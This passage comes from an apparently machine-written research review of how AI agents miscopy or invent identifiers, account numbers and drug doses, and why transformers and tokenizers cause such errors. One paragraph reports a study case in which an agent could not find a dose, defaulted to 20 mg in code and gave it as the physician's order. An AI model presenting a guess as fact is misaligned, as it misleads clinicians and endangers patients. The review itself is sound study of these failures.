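The similarity to Chethan's 43% is a coincidence. Pysklo and colleagues count runs rather than calls, and their category combines invented values with wrong data types, misnamed fields and correct values in the wrong field. They give no separate rate for invented values. One of their examples is a parameter error that doesn't involve an identifier. In it, gpt-oss-120b wrote "HIGH" as the priority of a task where Linear expected a number, and then guessed 3 when the answer was 2.

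In another example, Gemini 3 Flash opened a private channel in Slack and received the channel's ID, but two steps later it used a different ID, which the service rejected as not found. The two IDs have little in common beyond the first letter, so the error was not a slip of one or two characters. The model seems to have made up an ID when the right one was already in its context, something Hoang never observed with whole tables. The researchers chose this run from 4,032 as the best illustration of its category, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

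### Why might heavy users never see these errors?

Someone who works with agents every day may never have seen one get an ID wrong. We would expect this from the bare copying tests when the strings and the context are short. Many products also avoid making the model copy identifiers. AwardWise's live system, for example, sends flight records straight from the database to the customer's screen, so its users would see no garbled flight numbers even if the model copied badly.

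But users also miss many of the errors. Shan and colleagues found at least one invalid call in 32.3% of the successful coding runs they studied. When an agent recovered from an error that the researchers could trace, it typically took three steps. A developer who looks only at the finished work would not see these errors. Silent errors are even harder to notice, since a list of 55 flights looks complete even if 19 are missing.

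The rule of three can be adapted to allow for this. Suppose that a user would notice a share *d* of the errors an agent makes. If the user has seen *n* identifiers go by and noticed no error, the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above

3/(*dn*).

Someone who has watched an agent handle 5,000 identifiers and seen no errors, but would have noticed only one error in ten, can rule out only error rates above 0.6%, which is six times the 0.1% assumed in the earlier payment example. For payments, *d* is fairly high in the long run because unpaid suppliers complain, but by then the money has gone to someone else.

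### Which errors dominate, and do the rates apply to payments?

Studies that counted fabrications and miscopies separately found more fabrications. Chethan found 31 fabrications and reported no miscopies, though the questions contained no codes to copy. Hoang found invented flights in 36 replies and corrupted flight numbers in 25. Nearly all the fabrications occurred when nobody had supplied a code or a search had not run. Miscopies occurred mainly with large tables.

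Swaps, where the agent uses a real value that belongs to a different record, are probably the most undercounted errors. A study that searches only for values that don't exist will miss them. Studies that compared the result with the right answer found many. Together with missing rows, swaps account for most of Hoang's 99 failed replies. Even in the version of the travel agent where the model never rewrote the data, 22 of the 26 failures came from wrong filter settings, which select real flights that the customer did not want. The namesake errors in Zhao and colleagues' retail test, which occurred in about a quarter of conversations, were also swaps.

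None of these rates applies directly to payments. An invoice usually states the account number, so the agent has fewer missing details to fill in than Chethan's did and far fewer rows to handle than Hoang's. But a coding agent that gets a path wrong can usually try again, while a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

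The results are more useful for estimating which errors a firm should expect. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices. Ten have no bank details, and the agent invents an account number for 43% of them, or about four. Twenty come from suppliers whose names match another supplier on file, and the agent picks the wrong supplier for a quarter of them, or five. It miscopies 0.1% of the other 970, or about one.

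The first two rates are pessimistic, because one comes from a single open model that had no list of valid codes and the other from older models in a test designed to mislead them. But even if a newer model cut both rates by three-quarters, missing bank details and similar supplier names would still cause about twice as many errors as copying. The bank would reject most of the invented numbers, because few made-up IBANs have valid check digits, but the swapped numbers would all belong to real accounts. The number of errors of each kind depends largely on how many invoices lack bank details and how many suppliers have similar names, and a firm can count both in its own files.

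## What happens when the copied value is a dose?

Agents in hospitals and pharmacies have to copy doses as well as record numbers. A dose needs a number, a unit, a route (by mouth, into a vein) and a frequency, and changing any of these changes the treatment. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of methotrexate, which some patients take once a week. If someone enters "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly" as "once daily", the number is still right but the error can kill the patient.

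Exact match is a poor way to score copied doses, because "500 mg", "0.5 g" and "one 500 mg tablet" can all mean the same thing. Pharmacies often want the dose in tablets when the doctor has written it in milligrams, so an agent may have to convert the dose as well as copy it. Errors are also hard to spot, because a dose has no check digit and a wrong dose is often correct for another patient.

### Tenfold and thousandfold errors

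A patient on long-term treatment with the steroid prednisolone might take 5 mg a day, while an adult with a severe asthma attack might take 50 mg of it a day for a short time. If a doctor writes "5.0 mg" for the first patient and the copy loses the decimal point, that patient gets 50 mg, and neither the number nor the unit looks odd.

Confusing micrograms with milligrams changes a dose a thousandfold. Suppose a doctor orders 125 micrograms of digoxin, a heart drug, and the order form takes milligrams, so the correct entry is 0.125. An agent that copies the number without converting it orders 125 mg, or a thousand tablets, which almost any pharmacist would stop. If the agent converts the dose but puts the decimal point one place too far to the right, it orders 1.25 mg, or ten tablets. Doctors sometimes give about that much in divided doses over the first day of treatment, so a generous upper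 limit on the dose could let the order through.

### The nearest evidence to plain copying

No study appears to test dose copying on its own. The closest is probably *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026), which gave five open models the medication records of 200 synthetic patients and asked for the names of all active drugs, exactly as written. These names can include the strength, as in "Metformin 500 MG Oral Tablet", and a name with the wrong strength counted as an error. When Llama 3.3 received the records as JSON, it wrote no wrong names, but it left out at least one drug for four patients.

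The patients had a median of five active drugs, so the model copied roughly a thousand names. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or higher if many patients took the same drugs. The test also didn't cover how many tablets to take, or how often.

In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task on real records. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, to split the medication lists in hospital discharge summaries into fields such as dose, route and frequency. Three doctors then compared samples of 171 lists with the originals.

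| Doctors' judgement | Discharge medications (2,281 judgements) | Admission medications (2,047) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug missing | 21 | 11 |
| Wrong dose, frequency or other detail | 13 | 5 |
| Changed clinical meaning | 4 | 0 |
| Unsupported by the source | 7 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 551 | 388 |

*Errors and ambiguous entries in medication lists, from Schwethelm and colleagues. Two doctors judged some of the lists, so an error can count twice.*

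Excluding ambiguous entries, about 0.6% of judgements found a changed detail or meaning and 0.9% found a missing drug. For comparison, a typist who got 0.29% of fields wrong, the pooled rate for typing from clinical forms, would make a mistake in about 1.4% of five-field entries. Because errors added up over long lists, about 15% of the discharge lists still contained at least one.

The model didn't miscopy any digits in the two dose errors that Schwethelm and colleagues print. In one, the patient was due a single furosemide tablet, but the model recorded one tablet a day with no end date. In the other, the source described a calcium supplement as "500 mg(1,250mg)", and the model took the second number as the dose. That error resembles a swap, because the number was in the source but meant something else.

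### Doses in speech, summaries and rewritten instructions

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, can mishear a dose as well as miscopy it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had a panel of language models check the 565 notes. The panel confirmed 618 errors, some of them duplicates. Of these, 37 were wrong doses or wrong measurements, such as blood test results. In one consultation, the clinician allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the scribe wrote "500mg up to four times daily", half the maximum dose.

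The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication lists. Many were omissions, but one scribe replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Under a separate written clinical rubric, 476 of the 617 graded errors were critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or safety. This share is high partly because the researchers had already filtered out minor errors. The error count also depended on the reviewers' instructions. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 27.8% and a lenient reviewer in 96.5%. The study doesn't report how many doses the scribes got right, so it gives no error rate per dose.

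*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) gives rates per drug. Pharmacists wearing camera glasses recorded 100 simulated interviews covering 372 medications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up the medication histories.

- **Strength and form:** the model recorded 8 wrongly (2.2%), including 145 mg as 160 mg, and left out 2.
- **Dosing directions:** it recorded 2 wrongly (0.5%) and left out 1.

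From audio alone, the model got strength and form right for only 105 of the 372, mainly because it left out details that were visible on the packaging but not said aloud.

Summaries can also lose whole instructions. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a patient whose doctor had replaced atenolol with metoprolol and made several other changes. One model's discharge instructions left out all of the medication changes. A second set, from another model, mentioned metoprolol but didn't tell the patient to stop atenolol. A patient who followed the second set could end up taking both drugs, which do much the same job. These are selected examples, so they give no error rate.

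Rewriting carries similar risks. *Beyond GPT-4* discusses a study in which GPT-4 simplified 20 British guidelines on injectable medicines. At least one of the three pharmacists who reviewed the results found an omission in 30 of 153 subsections (20%) and a change of meaning in 18 (12%). All three agreed on omissions in only eight subsections, and they never all agreed on a change of meaning.

### Agents, missing doses and bad advice

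There is little evidence on agents that order drugs. MedAgentBench tests agents in a simulated health record, but only three of its 300 tasks require a medication order, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). That study added 15 tasks on replacing magnesium and potassium to get more cases.

Agents can also fabricate doses. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a test in which an agent had to find the dose in a physician's order. The file didn't give one, and the agent noted that it could not tell whether the dose was 15 mg or 20 mg. It then wrote code that returned 20 mg by default and gave that as its answer. A nurse who read only the answer would think the physician had ordered 20 mg.

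A model can read every dose correctly and still give bad clinical advice. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a woman who took a 2 mg and a 4 mg perindopril tablet each morning. The system flagged this as duplicate prescribing and recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist. Comparing the doses with her record would not have caught this error, because 6 mg was the correct total.

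### What Amazon Pharmacy tried

At Amazon Pharmacy, technicians enter each doctor's directions in standard wording, and a pharmacist checks the result. Pais and colleagues built MEDIC to suggest this wording. A small language model labels the parts of the doctor's text, such as dose and frequency, and ordinary code assembles them into a direction. The code makes no suggestion if a part conflicts with the drug database, if the frequency is missing or if one part has two values.

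The researchers compared MEDIC with other models on 1,200 prescriptions, counting errors that a pharmacist would have had to catch. An early version of Claude, given ten examples, made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC and 5.87 times as many clinically severe ones. In live use, MEDIC produced a 33% drop in the number of errors that pharmacists caught. Amazon kept the absolute rates confidential.

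Much of MEDIC's advantage came from making no suggestion when a prescription was difficult. Another model, trained on 1.5 million directions, made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC across all the prescriptions. But on the roughly 80% where MEDIC made a suggestion, the other model made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC.

Later work has also treated a missing dose as something a system must recognise. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* kept directions with no recoverable daily dose in its test set, so a method that always produced a number would fail on them. By 2026, Schwethelm and colleagues could use an off-the-shelf model to split up medication lists, a task for which Amazon had trained a specialised model.

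### Structured fields

Electronic prescriptions often have a free-text box for instructions. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* found that inaccurate entries in this box caused the most common errors needing a pharmacist's intervention. Separate fields for amount, unit, route and frequency let a program reject an order with no unit. If the unit comes from a fixed list, the program can also convert micrograms to milligrams, so the agent doesn't have to move the decimal point.

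Some directions don't fit into a single set of fields. *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task* gives the example of four tablets a day for a week, then three a day for another week, then two. The form needs a separate row for each period, or the agent will have to put part of the instruction back into free text.

Structured fields can also hold wrong values. A pharmacist quoted in *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies* thought many errors began when staff selected the wrong drug or strength while entering a prescription. A structured field would accept the daily furosemide tablet in Schwethelm and colleagues' study, because "one per day" is a valid frequency.

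### Range checks by age and weight

A range check compares a dose with the normal minimum and maximum for that drug and kind of patient. For children, the limits usually depend on weight. At 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, a child who weighs 12 kg should get 180 mg. A tenfold error gives 1,800 mg, or 150 mg per kilogram, which the check should reject. But the check relies on the recorded weight. The same child weighs about 26 pounds, and if someone enters 26 as kilograms, the check will accept 390 mg.

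Let *L* be the lowest dose that the check allows and *U* the highest. The check is certain to catch every tenfold error, in either direction, only if

*U* < 10*L*.

If the limits for prednisolone must allow both 5 mg and 50 mg, they can't catch a tenfold error that turns one dose into the other. To catch every doubling or halving, the upper limit would have to be less than twice the lower limit, which is too narrow a range for many drugs.

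In an example from *CuraView* (2026), "aspirin 81 mg" becomes "aspirin 325 mg", an error that a range check would probably miss. Many Americans take 81 mg a day to prevent heart attacks, and 325 mg is an ordinary tablet for pain. If a hospital allows adults 75 mg to 1,000 mg per dose, both amounts pass. Lowering the upper limit to 100 mg would catch this error but would also block correct orders for 325 mg. The program would need to check the dose against the doctor's order for this patient.

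The methotrexate error would also pass a check of dose size alone, because 20 mg is correct once a week. The program has to check the frequency as well.

### Comparison with the source order

A program can catch the changed aspirin dose by comparing the new entry with the doctor's order field by field, but it first has to find the right line of the order. It can also catch an omitted drug if it checks that every line of the order has a matching entry.

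*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes software that took numbers from the text around each drug's name and used them to correct the model's output. This step caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. In one case, it changed atorvastatin from once to twice a day because its search had reached the line for metformin.

A comparison can also miss an error if the program misreads the order. If it reads 50 mg as 500 mg and both the entry and the comparison use that reading, they will agree on the wrong dose. Handwriting is still hard for models to read. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 200 handwritten Indian prescriptions, and the models scored between 47% and 58% on the medicine tables. The benchmark doesn't score doses separately, but it shows why an agent should work from the electronic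 order if there is one.

### Pharmacist review

A pharmacist can question a dose even when it matches the order, because the doctor may have made a mistake. Pharmacists can also consider a patient's kidney function and other drugs, which a simple range check ignores. Staff may also repeat a spoken order back to the prescriber.

Pais and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a dispensing error rate of 1.5% in community pharmacies. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a trial in which physicians working with a language model detected more medication errors than either did alone. But a reviewer who sees only the agent's entry cannot tell that 325 mg of aspirin should have been 81 mg, so the original order has to be on the same screen.

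## Why do capable models miscopy, and what does tokenization add?

An ordinary program copies an account number by moving its characters from one place in memory to another, so no string is harder for it than any other. Before it writes each token, a language model has to work out which source token comes next. Research on how models do this explains why they copy random strings almost perfectly but fail on long, repetitive ones.

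Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain attention heads. A head scores every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on a weighted average of the information in those tokens. To copy a string, the model needs at least one head that puts most of its weight on the right source token at every step.

### Copying by position and by context

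Wen and colleagues describe two methods a model could use to copy text. It could copy by position, fetching the *k*-th token of the source when it writes the *k*-th token of the copy. Or it could copy by context, finding where the last few tokens it wrote occurred earlier and writing the token that followed them there.

Models use induction heads to copy by context. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, which uses two heads. A "previous-token" head in one layer records, for each token, which token came before it. An induction head in a later layer finds a token whose recorded predecessor matches the token just written, and copies it. When the researchers disabled the induction heads in trained models, forward copying collapsed.

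This method suits random strings because even a short part of such a string is nearly always unique. In a document with 500 random digits, a given three-digit sequence appears by chance about 0.5 times on average, and a given six-digit sequence about 0.0005 times. A model that matches the last six digits will therefore almost never find a false match.

### Two account numbers that begin alike

Real account numbers are less varied than random digits. Suppose that the British supplier from the earlier example banks at the same branch as another supplier in the batch:

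- GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32
- GB96 WEST 1234 5698 7612 03

Suppose also that both IBANs appear without spaces, that each character is one token, and that the agent has written GB82WEST1234569876. The next character should be 5. But the last four characters written, 9876, occur in both IBANs, followed by 5 in one and 1 in the other. Matching more characters doesn't help until the match is 15 characters long, because the last 14 characters written, WEST1234569876, are the same in both.

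If the model picks the wrong continuation, it will probably keep copying the other supplier's number and write GB82WEST12345698761203. The bank would reject this IBAN because its check digits are wrong. But many British payment forms ask for a sort code and an account number instead, and there the same one-character error would swap in the other supplier's real details, 123456 and 98761203.

A model that compared everything it had written so far with the source would avoid this mistake. Zhang and colleagues define such a rule for their copying software. The rule is to find the longest run of text that ends at the latest token and also occurs in the source, then list every place where that run could continue. In this example, the run is all 18 characters, and only one continuation fits.

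Spaces make the rule less useful. If the invoice prints the IBANs in groups of four and the agent drops the spaces, the source contains "98 76" rather than "9876". The longest matching run is then only 76, which appears in both IBANs but is followed by different characters in each.

This example is an inference from the theory. The experiments described below used random letters, strings of two symbols and filler text, so they don't show how often look-alike account numbers cause errors. Attention heads can match text loosely, and a well-trained model may learn to ignore spaces.

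### Why models don't simply copy by position

Copying by position would avoid the ambiguity, but the model has to know how far back to look. Wen and colleagues analyse a prompt with a source string of *n* tokens, a separator of *b* tokens, and then the copy. Each source token lies exactly

*n* + *b*

tokens before its copy. With a three-token separator, the distance is 11 for an eight-token string and 25 for a 22-token string. An agent may also read several documents between the invoice and the tool call, which adds thousands of tokens to the distance.

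Most current models represent position with rotary position embedding (RoPE). When an attention head compares two tokens, RoPE rotates each token's vector by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score depends partly on the distance between them. This makes it easy to learn a rule such as "look 25 tokens back", but harder to learn a rule where the distance changes with the length of the string.

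Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer cannot copy every string of 0s and 1s up to five symbols long if its position encoding depends only on distance, as RoPE does. They also construct a two-layer transformer with RoPE that can copy by position. Its first layer computes each token's position relative to fixed markers around the string, and its second layer uses this to match source and copy. The longest string it can copy grows roughly with the square of the permitted size of its weights. Large models have many more than two layers, so the one-layer limit can't explain their errors. More likely, they make errors because training leads them to copy by some other method.

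### What trained models learn

Training data affects which copying method a model learns. Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024), in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, trained eight-layer models to imitate ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that repeats parts of the user's message. Models trained on less repetitive text favoured matching content over the correct position once at least three tokens matched. The model trained on the least repetitive text did much worse on more repetitive text. Moderate repetition in training gave the best results across all the tests.

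Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models trained on evenly mixed strings of 0s and 1s, up to 100 symbols long. The models copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings made mostly of one symbol. Training on these uneven strings fixed the problem for strings of up to 100 symbols, but the models still failed on longer ones.

The researchers then examined the attention weights of a two-layer model as it miscopied a 100-symbol string. Some first-layer heads attended to the markers around the string, as copying by position would require. Others showed the diagonal pattern typical of induction heads. The second-layer head attended to the correct source symbols but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model mixes copying by position with induction, which would explain why errors increase with both length and repetition.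 But the attention evidence comes from a tiny model, and nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can inspect the attention weights of GPT-5.5 or Claude.

Veitsman and colleagues tested larger models, versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, by asking them to copy paragraphs of randomised lorem ipsum (meaningless filler text) about 500 tokens long. Nearly every error began at an ambiguous token, meaning one that was followed by different tokens at different places in the paragraph. Lorem ipsum uses few distinct words, so many of its tokens are probably ambiguous anyway, which weakens the result. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly.

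By this definition, almost every digit in a list of account numbers is ambiguous, because each of the ten digits is followed by several different digits across the list. Models must use more than the previous digit, or they could not copy random numbers as well as they do.

### Giving each token a row and a column

Wen and colleagues also tried to make copying by position easier with a two-dimensional version of RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break. If the source and the copy start at the same column on separate lines, each source token is directly above its copy, however long the string is. A single layer can then copy correctly, and one-layer models copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in their training data.

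The researchers also trained ordinary language models with each kind of position encoding, then trained them further on uneven two-symbol strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table shows the results for the largest models, which have 1.4 billion parameters.

| Test strings | Position encoding | 1,000 symbols | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one symbol | Standard RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
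| Mostly one symbol | Two-dimensional | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| Nested repeats | Standard RoPE | 21.6% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Nested repeats | Two-dimensional | 100% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

*Strings copied exactly, from Wen and colleagues.*

The two kinds of model scored about the same on common-sense questions (46.8% for the two-dimensional version, 45.9% for the standard one). Smaller models gained less. A two-dimensional model with 730 million parameters and a modest amount of training data copied only 12.8% of the uneven strings correctly at 4,000 symbols.

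These tests suit the method because the source and the copy are on separate lines with a fixed layout. An IBAN might start at column 12 on one invoice and column 30 on the next, while its place in the tool call stays the same, so the model would still have to work out the shift for each invoice. Wen and colleagues also built a version that learns its own rows and columns. It worked when they replaced the line break with another symbol, but that doesn't solve the problem of a shift that changes between invoices.

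### Why some models can't tell when a run should stop

A run of identical tokens causes a further problem, because the model has to stop at the right point. *Copying Under Repetition* explains why attention helps so little. If two source tokens are identical, a head that weights them 70:30 passes on the same average as one that weights them 10:90, so position can change the weights without changing the result.

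The length of the run can still affect the weight that a head gives to other tokens, such as the marker at the start of the string. If a head weights 300 b's and one marker equally, the marker gets 1/301 of the weight, or 0.332%. With 301 b's it gets 0.331%. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a difference this small can disappear, just as adding 1 to 1,000 still gives 1,000 on a calculator that keeps three significant digits.

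The paper proves that, for some models, adding another identical token eventually makes no difference to the scores for the next token. When such a model has correctly written the last b of a long run, its scores are the same as those that produced that b, so it keeps writing b. The proof covers models with no position encoding and some whose only position encoding is a penalty for distance, and it assumes a particular order of addition and rounding.

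It doesn't cover RoPE, so it can't explain Qwen3.5's failures on long runs of one letter. But small models with RoPE had similar trouble in the paper's experiments. At about 2,000 letters, near the longest length in their training data, they copied 97% of random strings correctly and 26% of strings that repeated a single letter. The 26% is an average of three training runs whose results varied widely.

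The paper's remedy is to rotate the information that a head passes on instead of the vectors that it compares. Each of four heads then counts tokens from the nearest marker, starting again after 5, 7, 11 or 13 steps. At token 100 the counts are 0, 2, 1 and 9. The same combination doesn't occur again until token 5,105, which is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps later.

Two-layer models with these clocks copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters, the longest length in their training data. Between 2,000 and 5,000 letters, they copied at least 98% of each kind of string on average. At 5,008 letters, their accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. This sudden drop is good evidence that the models were using the clocks. When the researchers applied the same rotations to the vectors that the heads compare, the models copied no string of 2,000 letters correctly. On strings of one repeated letter,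 they got every letter right but never stopped at the right point. The tests gave the models the correct earlier letters at each step, which makes copying easier than in practice.

### The output layer

A model may also find the right source token and still have trouble writing it. Its last layer turns an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, but the vector has far fewer numbers than there are tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that this bottleneck makes copying harder to learn. In a small model, this layer lost over 99% of the training signal, measured by the size of the gradient.

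They trained models with 135 million parameters on one of the simplest possible copying tasks, repeating a single symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, standard models reached only 34% accuracy. Models with an extra "copy-paste head" solved the task at every vocabulary size. This head points directly at earlier tokens, and the model mixes its prediction with the usual one:

*p*(token) = (1 − *λ*) *p*<sub>vocabulary</sub>(token) + *λ* *p*<sub>copy</sub>(token).

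The model sets *λ*, the weight given to copying, at each step. The copy-paste head can only propose tokens that already occur in the context, which should discourage invented ones. But it could still point to the wrong place and copy the wrong supplier's account number.

In a test closer to copying an identifier, Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in documents of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, up to 16 times the training length, and asked models with 1.7 billion parameters to retrieve it. The copy-paste head raised average accuracy only from 49.7% to 54.8% in standard models, but from 14.3% to 99.4% in models whose heads could see only the last 256 tokens. The researchers did not test larger models, so it is unclear how much the output layer contributes to errors in commercial ones.

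### Do models with linear attention copy worse?

Ordinary attention keeps a record of every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory and computation in long documents. Linear attention and other recurrent designs compress those tokens into a fixed-size memory. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes copying as a known weakness of such models and says that adding even a few ordinary attention layers can substantially reduce the gap on recall tasks.

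*Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers learn to recall information from the input far more slowly than ordinary attention. It concludes that models need attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. An agent often has to recall text from that far back when it copies an account number from a long email thread.

Hybrid models combine linear and ordinary layers. According to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each ordinary one. It copied random strings almost perfectly in *Copying Under Repetition*, so a mostly linear model can copy a short identifier well. Its failures on repeated letters may be unrelated to its linear layers. To find out, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary transformer trained on the same data.

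The test text also matters, because a model can guess some words in natural text from those before them. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares the two designs on copying natural text, so it includes a control in which the source is missing. Random account numbers would be a stricter test of memory because they leave almost nothing to guess.

### How tokenizers split numbers

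Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ in how they split numbers. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models and early versions of Llama give each digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of one, two or three digits. In an example of the second approach from *TokSuite* (2025), GPT-4 splits 1337 into 133 and 7. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes the same three-digit grouping in o200k_base, a more recent OpenAI tokenizer.

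Anthropic's token-counting service returns only totals, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used them to infer where numbers are split into tokens. The researchers gave two Claude models a 40-digit number, adding one digit at a time. The token count rose at the 1st, 4th, 7th and every third digit after that, which fits groups of three from the left. A space before the number added a separate token.

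These rules are enough to work out how a tokenizer would split most bank details.

| Text | Digits in groups of three | Tokens | Tokens with single digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98765432 | 987 · 654 · 32 | 3 | 8 |
| 01234567 | 012 · 345 · 67 | 3 | 8 |
| 1234567 | 123 · 456 · 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 12345698765432 | 123 · 456 · 987 · 654 · 32 | 5 | 14 |
| 1234 5698 7654 32 | 123 · 4 · ␣ · 569 · 8 · ␣ · 765 · 4 · ␣ · 32 | 10 | 17 |
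| 12-34-56 | 12 · - · 34 · - · 56 | 5 | 8 |

*Splits worked out from the rules, with ␣ for a space. Some tokenizers treat spaces and hyphens differently.*

The two long strings are the digits of the same IBAN, with and without spaces. An agent that reads the spaced version and writes the one without spaces can't copy the tokens in order. For instance, it reads 569 and 8 but has to write 456 and 987. With single-digit tokens, it only has to skip the spaces.

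Removing a leading zero has a similar effect. Without its zero, 01234567 has three different tokens, because every later digit moves up one place. Reformatting a phone number also changes its tokens. The British number 447700900123 splits into 447, 700, 900 and 123, but its domestic form, 07700900123, splits into 077, 009, 001 and 23.

Grouping can also turn repeated digits into repeated tokens. Without spaces, the digits of the Seychelles IBAN mentioned earlier split into 110, 100, 000, 000, 000, 014 and 97. If a model left out one of the 000 tokens, the IBAN would be three digits short.

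### How many tokens does a UUID take?

Many databases identify records with a UUID (universally unique identifier), a 128-bit number. A UUID is usually written as groups of 8, 4, 4, 4 and 12 hexadecimal characters (0–9 and a–f) joined by hyphens, according to a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards. Published token counts for one UUID range from about 10 to 24.

The lower figure comes from Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026), an engineering blog post that uses this example:

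019befe8-7c7e-7f5e-a498-b0fcc6cf8603

A tokenizer that separates digits from letters needs more than ten tokens for this string. If it groups up to three digits together, the string breaks into 11 groups of digits, 9 runs of letters and 4 hyphens, for a total of 24 pieces. Some tokenizers would attach a hyphen to the letter after it, which saves up to two tokens, while others might split a run such as "befe" in two. If each digit were a separate token, the total would be about 30.

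The figure of "about 10" tokens may therefore be an estimate rather than a measurement. A UUID has 36 characters, so the rule of thumb of four characters per token gives nine tokens. That rule is for English prose, where common words often have their own token, and it works badly for strings that alternate between letters and digits.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. Simon Willison, a programmer who built a token counter, found that the same text took 5,039 tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,335 with Opus 4.7. A token count for a UUID is therefore of little use without the exact string and the name of the tokenizer.

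Fewer tokens don't always make an identifier easier to copy. Developers can shorten a UUID to 22 characters by writing it in base64, which uses upper- and lower-case letters, digits and two symbols, but the model then has to get the case of every letter right.

### Does the way a number is split affect copying?

The best-known evidence on number tokenization concerns arithmetic. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments from 2024 in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better results than other ways of splitting numbers. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained small models to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokenization of the question and the answer separately. Most of the effect came from how the answer was tokenized.

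Arithmetic depends on place value, which can be obscured when digits are grouped into tokens from the left. In 1234 + 567, the token 123 stands for 1,230, while the token 567 stands for 567. To add the numbers, the model has to line up the columns and carry digits between them. To copy 1234, it only has to write 123 and then 4, regardless of their place values. A tokenizer that is bad for addition could therefore be good for copying.

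Some copying failures have nothing to do with awkward splits. In Wen and colleagues' two-symbol tests, models failed even though their tokenizers treated each symbol as one token (000 and 111 for some models, 0 and 1 for others). Godey and Artzi's test with different vocabulary sizes comes closer to measuring an effect of tokenization, since the tokenizer sets the vocabulary size. Their copy-paste head also brought no improvement in models that read text byte by byte, with a vocabulary of only 257. But these were small models, and neither test changed the format of an identifier.

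Spaces and hyphens could plausibly affect copying, but these experiments did not measure the effect. When the source and the copy are tokenized differently, the model has to regroup the digits as it writes. Models may do this easily, since *Broken Tokens?* (2025) argues that they can handle text split in unusual ways.

Using larger tokens could raise or lower the error rate. If every token had the same chance *q* of being wrong, the chance of an error in an eight-digit account number would be about 8*q* with one-digit tokens and 3*q* when digits are grouped in threes. But there is no reason to expect *q* to be the same, because the model chooses among ten options for a one-digit token and up to a thousand for a three-digit token. A single wrong token can also change three digits, so an error that looks like a swap of several digits may be one wrong choice.

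Dexter's engineers report that models occasionally returned the wrong UUID, sometimes with two characters swapped and sometimes with two IDs mixed up, so they replaced the UUIDs with short numbers. This shows that the problem occurs in real products, but not how much of it comes from tokenization rather than from length or from having many similar strings in one prompt. Researchers could isolate the effect of tokenization with *TokSuite*, a set of 14 models that have the same architecture, training data and starting weights but different tokenizers. They could give all 14 the same account numbers, with and without spaces, and attribute differences in the models' error rates to the tokenizer.

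## Does a model's confidence reveal a wrong copy?

Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a model that always picks the most likely token gives the right digit of an account number 45% and a wrong one 55%, it will write the wrong digit, but the harness could detect the near-tie and hold the payment. This check would take almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. It works only if the model assigns lower probabilities to its wrong copies than to its right ones.

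### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the copies to which it gives 90% confidence are correct. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out two common measures. For the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort *N* outputs into groups with similar confidence, then average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group *B* by its size:

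ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *N*) × |accuracy(*B*) − confidence(*B*)|.

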